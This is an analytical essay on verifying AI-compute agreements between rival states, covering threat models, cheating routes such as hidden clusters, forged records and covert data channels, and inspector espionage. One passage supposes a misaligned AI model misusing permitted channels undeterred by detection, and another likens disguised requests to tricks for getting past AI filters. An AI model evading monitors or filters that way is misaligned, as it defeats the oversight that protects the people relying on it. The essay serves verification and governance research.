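# Verification between states that distrust each other: threat models and standards of soundness

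## What verification between distrustful states has to prove

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the member states of an international agreement can assess each other's compliance. Some of these processes don't require a rival's cooperation, such as photographing its territory from orbit or running spies there. Others require the rival to open its sites or records for examination, and under some agreements both states do this at the same time. Verification methods for nuclear arms control have been refined over decades, while work on verification for artificial intelligence (AI) is only a few years old.

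Distrust makes verification difficult for both sides. A state that cheats will claim to comply, just as a compliant state will, so the claim alone gives a rival no evidence of compliance. An inspection thorough enough to expose a violation may also expose military or industrial secrets, and the inspected state has to consider that the inspectors may have come for those.

If neither side can settle its doubts about the other, they cannot reach agreements that both would prefer. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes the exchange as a sign of how contested one-sided restraint is. Better verification can change what governments are willing to sign. Harack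 and colleagues recount that new ways of verifying missiles made more agreements realistic towards the end of the Cold War. These methods helped make possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles.

### Truth and verdict

The *prover* is the state whose compliance is in question, together with the companies and people it controls. The *verifier* is the state or body that checks the prover's claims. Both terms come from computer security, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI agreements.

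At the end of a check the verifier either passes the prover or flags a possible violation. The prover, meanwhile, either complied or did not. That gives four cases:

| What is true | The system passes the prover | The system flags the prover |
|---|---|---|
| The prover complies | Correct pass | False alarm |
| The prover violates the agreement | False accept (a missed violation) | Detected violation |

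The verifier sees the verdict but not whether the other state complied. A pass may be correct or a false accept, so the verifier's confidence has to come from knowing how often the system errs when a state complies and how often it errs when a state cheats.

*Completeness* concerns the top row: an honest prover passes, except with a small, stated probability. *Soundness* concerns the bottom row: the system accepts a false claim of compliance only with a small, stated probability, whatever the prover does within the *threat model*. A threat model is a stated list of what an adversary wants, what it can do and what the designers assume it cannot do. If $S$ is the set of cheating strategies that the threat model allows, a system is sound to level $\varepsilon$ when

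$$\max_{s \in S} P(\text{pass} \mid \text{violation by strategy } s) \le \varepsilon.$$

The definition takes a maximum over strategies because the prover chooses which one to use. A check that catches 95 of every 100 cheats drawn at random may catch none of the cheats a capable state would choose, in which case it is unsound despite its good average. The bound $\varepsilon$ also covers only the strategies that the threat model allows. If the model assumes that the prover won't bribe the technicians, and the prover does, $\varepsilon$ no longer limits the chance that cheating goes undetected.

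A system can avoid every false alarm by passing everybody, or catch every violation by flagging everybody, so designers have to achieve both properties together, at error rates that the two states accept in advance. They also have to say how large a violation the system should catch and how soon, because missing a year of forbidden work is worse than missing an afternoon of it. The *detection probability* is the chance that the system flags a violation of a stated size within a stated time.

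A prover can also refuse to cooperate, which would leave the verifier without a verdict. Baker and colleagues point to the practice in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may presume that a state which refuses access has something to hide. An agreement can also define refusal as a violation in its own right. (They use "complete" in another sense, for a declaration that leaves nothing out. That is a property of the prover's paperwork, whereas completeness as defined above is a property of the check.)

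### An example with 100,000 chips

An *AI chip* is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI systems do in large amounts. A *data centre* is a building that houses these chips and their power and cooling. A *cluster* is a set of chips that work together, and one data centre may hold several. A *training run* is the long computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to fit data. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer customers' questions. The same chips can do either, so an outsider who has found a data centre still does not know which it is being used for.

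A *hash* is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same string. A state that hands over the hash of a record therefore makes a *commitment*, which fixes the record's contents without revealing them.

Suppose that State A declares 100,000 AI chips. Under an agreement with State B, it must also declare every training run above an agreed amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so State A has declared roughly 0.5% of the world's stock.

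1. While the chips work, State A stores records of each workload: the code, the data, intermediate results and the outcome. It sends State B only the hashes.
2. Later, State B picks some of the records at random and tells State A which ones.
3. State A brings those records to a small, secure data centre that both states oversee. Machines there hash the records again. A mismatch with the earlier commitment shows that State A has altered or swapped something.
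4. The same machines re-execute the recorded work, meaning that they run it again and compare the results. State B learns whether they match. It does not see the model or the data.

State A commits to its records before it knows which ones State B will pick, so it cannot alter incriminating ones afterwards. The machines can re-execute short stretches of a frontier training run between saved intermediate results, without repeating the whole run, which can occupy thousands of chips for months.

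None of the parts is new. Koopmanschap and Barten credit the idea of rerunning declared workloads to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes pairing commitments with a neutral data centre. State A's main burden is storage, because it has to keep everything it has hashed for as long as the agreement requires. If it doesn't, it can no longer show that it complied.

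### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement "State A complies" combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Baker and colleagues started from an International Atomic Energy Agency framework and split the verifier's job into subgoals. The three that matter most here are to show that declared activity was as described (subgoal 1.A), that nothing else happened at declared sites (2.A), and that no undeclared sites exist (2.B).

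**Declared activity was as described.** State A would make this claim false if it trained a large model and recorded the work as ordinary inference, or understated the size of a run. Re-execution is meant to detect this. Random sampling makes it practical, because the number of records State B must check depends on the share that is false and hardly at all on the total. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing it. This assumes that re-execution detects any false record it checks. AI computations do not always give identical results twice, so State B has to set a tolerance loose enough for honest work to pass but tight enough to limit what State A can hide.

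**Declared sites did nothing else.** Every record that State B samples could be accurate even if State A also used the same chips at night for a training run it never recorded. Sampling the records cannot reveal work that State A left out of them, so State B needs an independent total to compare them with. Over a 30-day month, 100,000 chips have 72 million chip-hours available. If the declared work adds up to 60 million, State B needs evidence that the chips were idle for the other 12 million. Power meters could supply some of that evidence.

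Another option is to stop State A from choosing what to hash. Cankaya and colleagues propose taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world, which would hash all the traffic, at the scale of 100,000 chips or more. Nobody has yet built such a device. The design also assumes that somebody watches the building for other ways data could leave, and it would stop the results of secret work from leaving over the tapped wires without preventing the work itself.

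Experiments with electrical measurements show how much this claim depends on the accuracy of the declarations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the current that chips draw matches reference recordings of declared workloads. The check worked when the reference set held every declared workload. When one was missing, honest work usually set off false alarms, and when the set included training, the monitor could no longer detect hidden training. The study used recordings of its own honest runs, which a cheating state would not provide.

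The same experiment shows why the parties must agree on what an alarm means. The check was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, while a separate detector trained to recognise AI training raised no alarm. An alarm over an undeclared weather simulation is false if State A only has to declare large training runs, but correct if it has promised to account for all the work its chips do.

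**No undeclared sites exist.** State A could pass every check described so far and still do its forbidden training in a building that State B doesn't know about. The claim covers a whole territory, so clean inspections at declared sites are no evidence for it. The hidden chips could also be inside a known data centre, a case that Baker and colleagues distinguish from stand-alone clusters. The evidence has to come from satellite images, electricity use, sales records, whistleblowers, intelligence, and tracking chips from the factory onwards.

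Koopmanschap and Barten indicate how much such evidence can reveal today. Epoch AI, using public sources and concentrating on large sites, identified facilities that house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It could name the owning company for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide, and between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Even the low end of that range exceeds everything State A has declared. Satellites can reliably identify facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. A determined search by governments would find more than a research group using public documents, but how much more is unknown.

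They expect this claim to become uncheckable first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of those to rule out. Tracking every new chip from the factory would help a great deal, because State B would then need to search only for chips that existed before the agreement began. Yet when Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals, they found more attention to controlling monitored facilities than to either chip acquisition or hidden capacity.

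Baker and colleagues have a fourth subgoal (1.B), to check that honestly declared activity is also permitted. It barely arises for State A, whose duty is to declare. Under an agreement that banned certain models or required safety tests before release, State B would have to examine the declared models themselves, and an accurate declaration could reveal a violation.

The split matters because a cheating state needs only one way through. It will take the route where it is least likely to get caught, so if $d_{1A}$, $d_{2A}$ and $d_{2B}$ are the detection probabilities for the three claims, the probability for the system as a whole is roughly

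$$D \approx \min(d_{1A},\, d_{2A},\, d_{2B}).$$

If hidden sites are State A's best option, State B gains nothing by re-executing ten times as many records. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is approximate. The route that is easiest to hide may be too expensive to use, and a state might split a violation between unrecorded work at declared sites and work at a hidden one, keeping each part below the size that triggers a check. They suggest a buffer against such splitting, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole.

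### Where AI verification stands in late 2026

AI verification has detailed proposals and early experiments, but no treaty system in operation. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Many more proposals have followed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, including ways to find covert projects.

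Working demonstrations are fewer and smaller. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in workloads declared as inference, provided that the chips train in step. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have run code on data that each kept private, after all sides had inspected the code. Harack thinks that companies and regulators could use that approach at scale now, but he would not rely on the underlying hardware to withstand a serious attack by the United States or China. The newest survey, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), still describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

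Diplomacy is further behind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In mid-November, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the emergency notification mechanism was not yet operational. Even a working channel would carry only what each government chose to report. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this commitment, so a verifier would have no agreed wording to check either state's conduct against.

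## Describing what a cheating state can and will do

State B has to write down its threat model before it can say how good its checks are. If it assumes too weak a cheater, a low calculated error rate means little. If it assumes a cheater that can do anything, no verification system will ever pass, and the states will have no agreement to sign.

Three papers describe the prover for AI agreements in some detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check limits on training. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, proposes a monitoring system for data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also by Scher, deals with bans on research. All three come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so their agreement on a point reflects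 a single school's judgement.

### What to write down about the prover

A description of a cheating state should start with its aim, because the aim determines how many chips a violation needs. Scher and Thiergart consider a forbidden training run on thousands of chips, but forbidden research can need far fewer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study by Barnett, which found that around half of the innovations behind two well-known models took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a high-end AI chip, can supply. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes many more chips.

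Cankaya considers the secret use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest kind of cheating to detect. He argues that a system able to catch this would also catch secret training, because it would have to account for all the work the chips did. This argument applies only to chips the system monitors.

State B also has to decide who counts as the prover. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies collude, so a company's records cannot corroborate the government's. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* instead names three actors: a state running a secret project with excellent security, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and rogue academics with few resources. The choice affects which checks are worth having. For example, under one of the paper's mechanisms, several employees from different divisions sign statements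 that no forbidden research is under way. Scher calls this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

Scher and Thiergart assume that states may spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification. They warn against judging what a state could do by what companies do today to save money. Without restrictions, developers would probably train in a few large data centres, but a cheating state might spread the same work across many small ones despite the inefficiency.

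They assume that attackers physically possess the chips and belong to the top category of a published scale of cyber capability. Unlike an ordinary hacker, such an attacker doesn't have to break into a building or a network, because it owns both. Cankaya concludes that neither side should trust any information-processing chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

Patience matters because a state can cheat slowly to avoid detection. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times longer. A three-month run would then take over 25 years. They present this figure as a target without deriving it, and add that weaker measures could still be useful in combination. The verifier can also benefit from patience. Cankaya points out that State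 B can re-examine stored records with newer software, so a cheater has to evade detection by tools that do not exist yet.

The most disputed entry is how much risk of exposure the prover accepts, and the covert adversary discussed below is one answer to it. The last entry lists assumptions about what the prover cannot do. Some rest on mathematics, such as the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash. Others rest on the state of industry. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring could probably prevent secret production of advanced chips for years, since fewer than 20 plants make them, but they worry that highly capable AI could open up other ways to produce chips. Cankaya's assumptions rest partly on guards and sensors, which must continuously monitor who enters a data centre, which devices they touch and whether anyone has moved a cable. State B needs a way to notice when an assumption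 that rests on industry or on guards and sensors stops being true.

### The ways to cheat and the traces they leave

A state with an *undeclared site* falsely claims to have none. The site needs a building, power, cooling, chips that are missing from the register, and people who keep quiet. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for the buildings may work for data centres with more than 50,000 chips, but that tracking the chips is more reliable, because a state can easily hide AI chips among other computers. States may also try unusual locations, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) assesses whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would reveal a cluster there, and notes that nobody has shown such sites to be feasible at the scale of frontier training.

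People leave traces too. Researchers write down their ideas and experiments, hiring and chip rentals involve payments, and any member of staff may become a whistleblower. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find covert projects. It adds that they may become less effective once AI systems can do AI research themselves, because a secret project would then still need chips but not human experts, so fewer people would know about it.

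In *hidden work at a declared site*, the prover falsely claims that its declared sites did only the declared work. It needs no new chips, only a cover story for the chip-hours spent on the hidden work and a way to get the results out. The hidden work leaves gaps in the chip-hour accounts, power use that the declared work does not explain, and unexplained data on the network. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a way to limit the unexplained data. A device hashes all network traffic, and the prover must answer random challenges by showing that a permitted computation predicts the selected outputs well. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the outputs can carry.

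A cheater could also try to send data around such a device, for example by radio or along power lines. Cankaya's draft suggests that holding these hidden channels below kilobits per second is far more achievable than closing them completely. How much that helps depends on the cheater's aim. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry more than a million words of text a day, enough for many answers from a secretly used model. Cankaya lists as an open question how much undeclared work a red team (a group of hired attackers) could do through channels of a given size.

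With *forged or selectively kept records*, the prover misrepresents its declared activity. It needs control over its own logs and a false story consistent with all the other evidence. Forgery leaves mismatched hashes and results that re-execution cannot reproduce. Selective keeping leaves gaps, which the prover will blame on failed disks. If the verifier has its own monitors, the prover cannot simply switch them off, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. Cankaya points out that the prover would have to make the monitors produce plausible false output that also passes later checks.

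*Custom or altered hardware* can serve any of these routes. It takes specialist engineers and access to the supply chain, the construction site or the installed equipment. A tampered monitor could hide secret work. A chip that reports its own location could help hide a secret site because, as Scher and Thiergart explain, anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can make another device answer in its place. They think existing chips are probably not secure against top-tier states. The traces are physical, such as a broken seal or an unexpected component, but a hardware backdoor may leave none that an inspector could find.

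*Using permitted systems for forbidden purposes* requires almost nothing beyond a user with a login. Every record can be true and every chip accounted for, so this method makes none of the three claims false, only the further claim that the declared activity was permitted. The only traces are in the content of the requests and answers, which users can disguise. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* compares the disguises to the tricks people already use to get past AI companies' filters. It also notes that inference takes relatively few chips, so monitoring would have to cover nearly all clusters to give much confidence.

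*Work moved abroad or split into small pieces* exploits the limits of what an agreement covers. Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training methods to let several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out one large run together. Twenty such clusters would match everything State A has declared. The prover needs software that tolerates slow connections and, for work abroad, a host country or landlord who asks few questions. The work leaves evidence in contracts, payments and regular traffic between sites. Running the pieces at declared sites under separate labels makes the declarations false, while running them at hidden sites makes the claim about undeclared sites false. State B may have no right to inspect sites in a third country.

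A state can also divide a project by stage, developing a new training method on a small secret cluster and then using it at scale on large monitored ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes to catch this by reviewing the code of declared training runs for methods that nobody had published or reported.

*Open breakout* means that State A expels the inspectors and uses its declared chips as it likes. It needs only those chips and a willingness to face the consequences. State B will know almost at once, so better detection would not help it. The time State A still needs to finish is what matters. Scher and Thiergart mostly leave overt violations aside.

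### Would a cheating state avoid being caught?

Cryptographers traditionally design for two kinds of opponent. A *semi-honest* one follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, while a *malicious* one may do anything. Protocols that are secure only against semi-honest opponents give weak protection, but those that are secure against malicious ones are less efficient. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced a third kind, the *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat only if it expects to go undetected. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many political and diplomatic settings well, because institutions there cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught.

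Their setting is a joint computation by parties who keep their inputs private. They measure a protocol by its *deterrence factor*, here $d$. If a strategy would cheat successfully with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{the honest parties detect cheating}) \ge d \cdot p.$$

They write $d$ as $\varepsilon$, but here a high value is good, whereas a high soundness error, also written $\varepsilon$, is bad. In their main protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one to check that they are correct. With three copies and the parameter of a second safeguard also set to three, $d$ is one half. With both at ten, it is about nine tenths. This is much more efficient than full protection against a malicious opponent, but a cheater who goes undetected may learn the other side's secrets or determine the result.

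A treaty member that cheats may well do so covertly, because it gains from both the forbidden work and its rival's continued restraint, and exposure would end that restraint. Cankaya's design relies on this need for secrecy. He argues that an open attacker can try as often as it likes, while a covert one loses the first time it fails to hide. The verifier can therefore layer several imperfect checks until the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating.

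Cankaya acknowledges that State A could build replicas of State B's monitoring equipment and practise in secret until an attack works reliably. He answers that the attack would still have to get through every layer of defence at each attempt, using a flaw that open testing had missed in deliberately simple devices. This is only partly reassuring, because the idea that one failure is enough assumes that every attempt carries a fresh risk, and a well-rehearsed attack on a device may work as well the hundredth time as the first. Rehearsal helps less against random sampling, because State A cannot use a replica to learn which records State B will pick.

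Violations that can be passed off as accidents are a bigger problem. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol practically never accuses an honest party, since otherwise anyone caught cheating could blame an anomaly. A mathematical protocol can meet this condition, but a data centre probably can't. Cankaya writes that a hash may fail to match because of cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a misjudgement by the checking software. If State B accepts excuses, deterrence weakens, but if it treats every fault as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two states to test for typical false alarms in advance and to agree on stages of disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice.

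Aumann and Lindell allow a party that halts midway to count as a cheat, even though honest computers also crash. They argue that an honest party can save its work to disk and resume, so a crash that also destroys the disk at the critical moment is highly suspicious. If an agreement required backups, it could treat State A's missing records the same way.

A state may also cheat when it expects to be caught, if the gain is large enough. Aumann and Lindell do not assume that a covert adversary will always avoid capture. In the strongest version of their definition, a cheater who is caught learns nothing, but in a weaker version it keeps what it learned, which they compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. A secret training run resembles the weaker version. If State B detects the run after its last step, State A still has the model, and a government that expected a decisive advantage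 from it might accept near-certain detection by then.

Cankaya notes that consequences for cheating have to arrive in time. Little research examines what those consequences would be. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020) observes that Aumann and Lindell do not consider what happens after detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of AI agreements also stops at detection. State B may also need to convince its allies that cheating occurred. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), the basic covert model gives the honest party no way to prove the cheating to others. Asharov and Orlandi addressed this gap in 2012 with a proof that any third party can check.

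Cankaya's draft proposes that AI agents inspect sampled work for banned uses. One commenter on the draft expected the agents to flag so much innocent work that a cheater could talk the verifier into disregarding the flags. Another added that a cheater need not evade the samples, because it could keep its conduct within the normal range of errors and wait for the verifier to learn from false alarms to ignore anomalies. This last objection seems to me the most serious, because a single detection deters only if a flag reliably indicates cheating. Cankaya does not reply to it in the discussion. The objection has less force for State A, because State B does not have to judge what State A uses its models for.

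Cankaya did reply to other criticisms. One critic said exact re-execution would require every part of the software to behave identically each time, which would slow down all work and push serious projects onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that repeatable results are the norm for inference and that he had tested this across different hardware. The critic accepted this for inference but maintained that training is harder. Another commenter objected that the design fails if a government and its companies can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called the problem very important, but said it was outside the scope of his draft and more political than technical.

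Another objection was that both parties in the draft's threat model are coalitions of people, but a misaligned AI model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could misuse permitted channels while its owners complied. The prospect of being caught later might not deter such a model.

### A threat model for State A

State B could describe State A as follows. The values are illustrative, and negotiators would have to argue over each of them.

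| Entry | What State B assumes | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | The government and all companies under its control act as one | Company records do not corroborate official ones |
| Aim | Complete one training run above the agreed size without declaring it | Banned uses of declared models are left out, because State A only has to declare |
| Budget | Billions of dollars for evasion alone | State A will accept waste that no company would |
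| Access | It owns the 100,000 declared chips and writes its own records; it may hold undeclared chips at home or abroad, and may bribe or coerce staff | Inspections interrupt this access but do not end it |
| Skills | It has world-class hackers and chip engineers, and replicas of State B's equipment | An attack that works once may work every time |
| Patience | It will prepare for years and accept a run many times slower than usual, but not 100 times slower | Better training methods would shorten the run |
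| Tolerance for exposure | It hides until the model is finished, risks faults it can explain away, and may then break out openly | State B has to detect the run before it ends |
| Assumed impossible | Finding two files with the same hash; predicting State B's random picks; making advanced chips in secret; moving equipment past the guards at declared sites | State B must keep watching the chip plants and the guards |

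In this model, State B is most exposed to a slow run on hidden chips. Suppose the forbidden run would normally take 50,000 chips three months. With 5,000 hidden chips, State A would need 30 months if the smaller cluster is equally efficient, and according to the table, it would wait that long. To stretch the run to the 25 years that Scher and Thiergart's target implies, State B would have to limit the hidden stock to about 500 chips.

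Satellite searches are little help at that scale. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that even the 10,000-chip threshold for detecting a site rests on a single analysis, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. State B would have to rely mainly on counting chips, and 500 is only 0.5% of the number State A has declared.

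## Protecting the inspected state from a spying verifier

State A also needs a threat model, with State B as the adversary, because even a fully compliant state may have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

Cankaya makes the same worst-case assumption about the verifier as about the prover, which is that a government and all its companies work together. The verifier's side would be trying to steal model weights, code and training data. State B may also want to identify military targets or give its own companies a commercial lead.

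### What a verifier could learn

Inspectors see more than the thing they came to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that spies among them can recruit sources, help to organise a coup or work out where to strike. Inspections can also expose a weakness that the state wants to hide. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned against arms inspections because they would reveal that some war stocks had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers worried about France in particular, because Britain had guaranteed its security and inspections would show how little the guarantee was worth.

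An instrument has to read confidential data before it can hash it. A device that State B built could hide some of that data in the timing of its optical signals, or in properties of the light that an ordinary receiver does not measure. It could also be designed to leak one bit by failing, since State B would notice the failure.

**Stored data** may reveal more later than they do now. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. State B could combine these records with satellite images and data on power use, hiring and publications, then analyse them all again in ten years with better AI. Such re-analysis helps State B expose old violations, but it also poses a risk to State A that nobody can measure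 today.

The information revealed by **repeated queries** adds up. If each answer can take one of $m$ values, $q$ answers reveal at most $q \log_2 m$ bits, not counting what their timing reveals. At 10,000 yes-or-no answers a day, State B would need over two million years to extract a one-terabyte model, but 256 well-chosen questions could extract a 256-bit encryption key. State A therefore needs to control which questions State B may ask, as well as how many.

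State A's half of the threat model might look like this:

| Entry | What State A assumes about State B |
|---|---|
| Verifier | The government and its companies act as one, and its spies may work inside a neutral inspection body |
| Aims | AI secrets, military targets and commercial advantage |
| Access | Inspectors on site, devices that read State A's traffic, and a growing archive of hashes and verdicts |
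| Skills | World-class hackers and chip engineers now, and better analysis tools later |
| Tolerance for exposure | It avoids thefts that State A could prove, but draws every inference it can from data it legitimately holds |
| Assumed impossible | Recovering a record from its hash, unless State B can guess the record |

The fifth row shows a limit to how well deterrence can protect State A. A covert adversary may decide not to plant a transmitter because someone could find it, but nobody can catch an analyst drawing conclusions from a legitimate archive. State A therefore has to decide beforehand what goes into the archive.

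### When no level of access works

Coe and Vaynman modeled this problem with two states, one that could arm in secret and one that could respond with war or its own arms build-up. In each period the first state may try to arm, at a cost $k$, and it succeeds with probability $\lambda$. A success becomes obvious at once. Monitoring reveals a failed attempt with probability $\tau$, which rises with inspectors' access. Both states value the next period at a fraction $\delta$ of the present one.

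An agreement saves the two states the costs of arming and conflict. Call this surplus $S$, and let $G$ be what the prover gains from being armed rather than caught and punished. The prover has no reason to cheat in secret if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k.$$

The left side is the prover's maximum loss if its attempt is discovered, multiplied by the probability of discovery. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating. This condition sets a minimum for $\tau$.

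A second condition sets a maximum. Let $W(\tau)$ be what the verifier could get from an attack or an arms build-up, using what it learned from inspections. Let $R$ be what the prover could expect if it expelled the inspectors and armed openly, and $T$ the total value of future peace to both. The agreement can satisfy both states only if

$$\delta W(\tau) + R \le T.$$

As access increases, $W(\tau)$ rises, until the verifier would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement.

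No level of access is acceptable to both states if State B's own satellites and spies can't detect cheating reliably enough, and the extra access it would need is more than State A can safely allow. Suppose State B needs a 60% chance of detecting an attempt to cheat in each period, but access that raised its chance above 40% would make attacking State A more attractive to it than the agreement. State A then can't safely offer what State B needs, although both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

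Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections leaked nothing of military value, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. State B would see any violation as it happened and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. The model leaves out false alarms. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much, but a higher rate would make agreements harder to sustain. This matters for AI checks that sometimes flag honest work.

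What the states agree to ban affects how much access inspectors need and how much else they see. Factories that make the material for nuclear bombs are large, few and slow, so inspectors can check a ban on production with relatively little access. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, needs little space and can pass for conventional explosives testing. To check a ban on this step, inspectors might have to visit many military bases, where they would also see much that had nothing to do with the ban.

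### Inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq to check whether it had given up its banned weapons. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him.

Coe and Vaynman, citing research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and "reportedly" used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In their conclusion they use "reportedly" for the penetration as well, so their account establishes neither point beyond dispute. The evidence for Iraqi fears is firmer, because captured recordings include Saddam and his senior officials discussing whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

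The most disputed sites explain those fears. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such places.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Leaks from inspections did not bring down the regime by themselves, since the coup plots and assassination attempts had failed. But by resisting inspection, Iraq left doubts about its weapons unresolved, and Coe and Vaynman argue that these doubts contributed to the war that brought down the regime.

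Iraq's wish to protect Saddam cannot explain all of its conduct. For years after the Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one, and much of this became known only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that thorough enough inspections could still have satisfied the United States, since the Iraq Survey Group later established the facts at modest cost. But the Group searched Iraq under occupation, after its government had fallen.

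The case weakens the presumption, common in nuclear inspections, that a state refusing access is hiding a violation. By the late 1990s, Iraq was no longer hiding weapons, but it still had other secrets to protect. The case also shows the limits of a neutral monitor, which in principle could receive full access and report only whether a state complied. UNSCOM belonged to the United Nations, but Iraq still had reason to fear that American intelligence was working through it.

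### Technologies that civilians also use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why some technologies make this trade-off worse than others do. It classifies weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. When the uses look alike, the verifier has to inspect more closely, and when the technology is highly integrated, close inspection exposes other weapons and trade secrets.

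| | Few, specialised uses | Woven into military and civilian life |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Secrets at risk, but satellites or limited inspections can be enough: warships, aircraft |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Close inspection needed, but states can tolerate it: nuclear technology | The "dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970 |

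A state can accept close inspection of its nuclear technology even if it fears spying. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency for industrial espionage. But inspecting a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft, and the officials also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

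Anti-satellite weapons fall in the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the Shuttle was not an anti-satellite weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American satellites.

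Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and placed five in the dead zone for at least part of their history. The only arms control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. They expect limits on military AI to fail for the same reasons. This forecast goes beyond their data, because they left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as a technology that enables many other capabilities.

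State A's agreement is also easier to verify than one that requires State B to tell military models from civilian ones, because State A must declare every large training run whatever its purpose. Daley places large computing clusters between the easy and the hard cases. They are big industrial sites that use a lot of power, which helps State B to find them, but one cluster may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. State A's greater difficulty is therefore likely to be protecting its other secrets.

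### Four defences and what they cost

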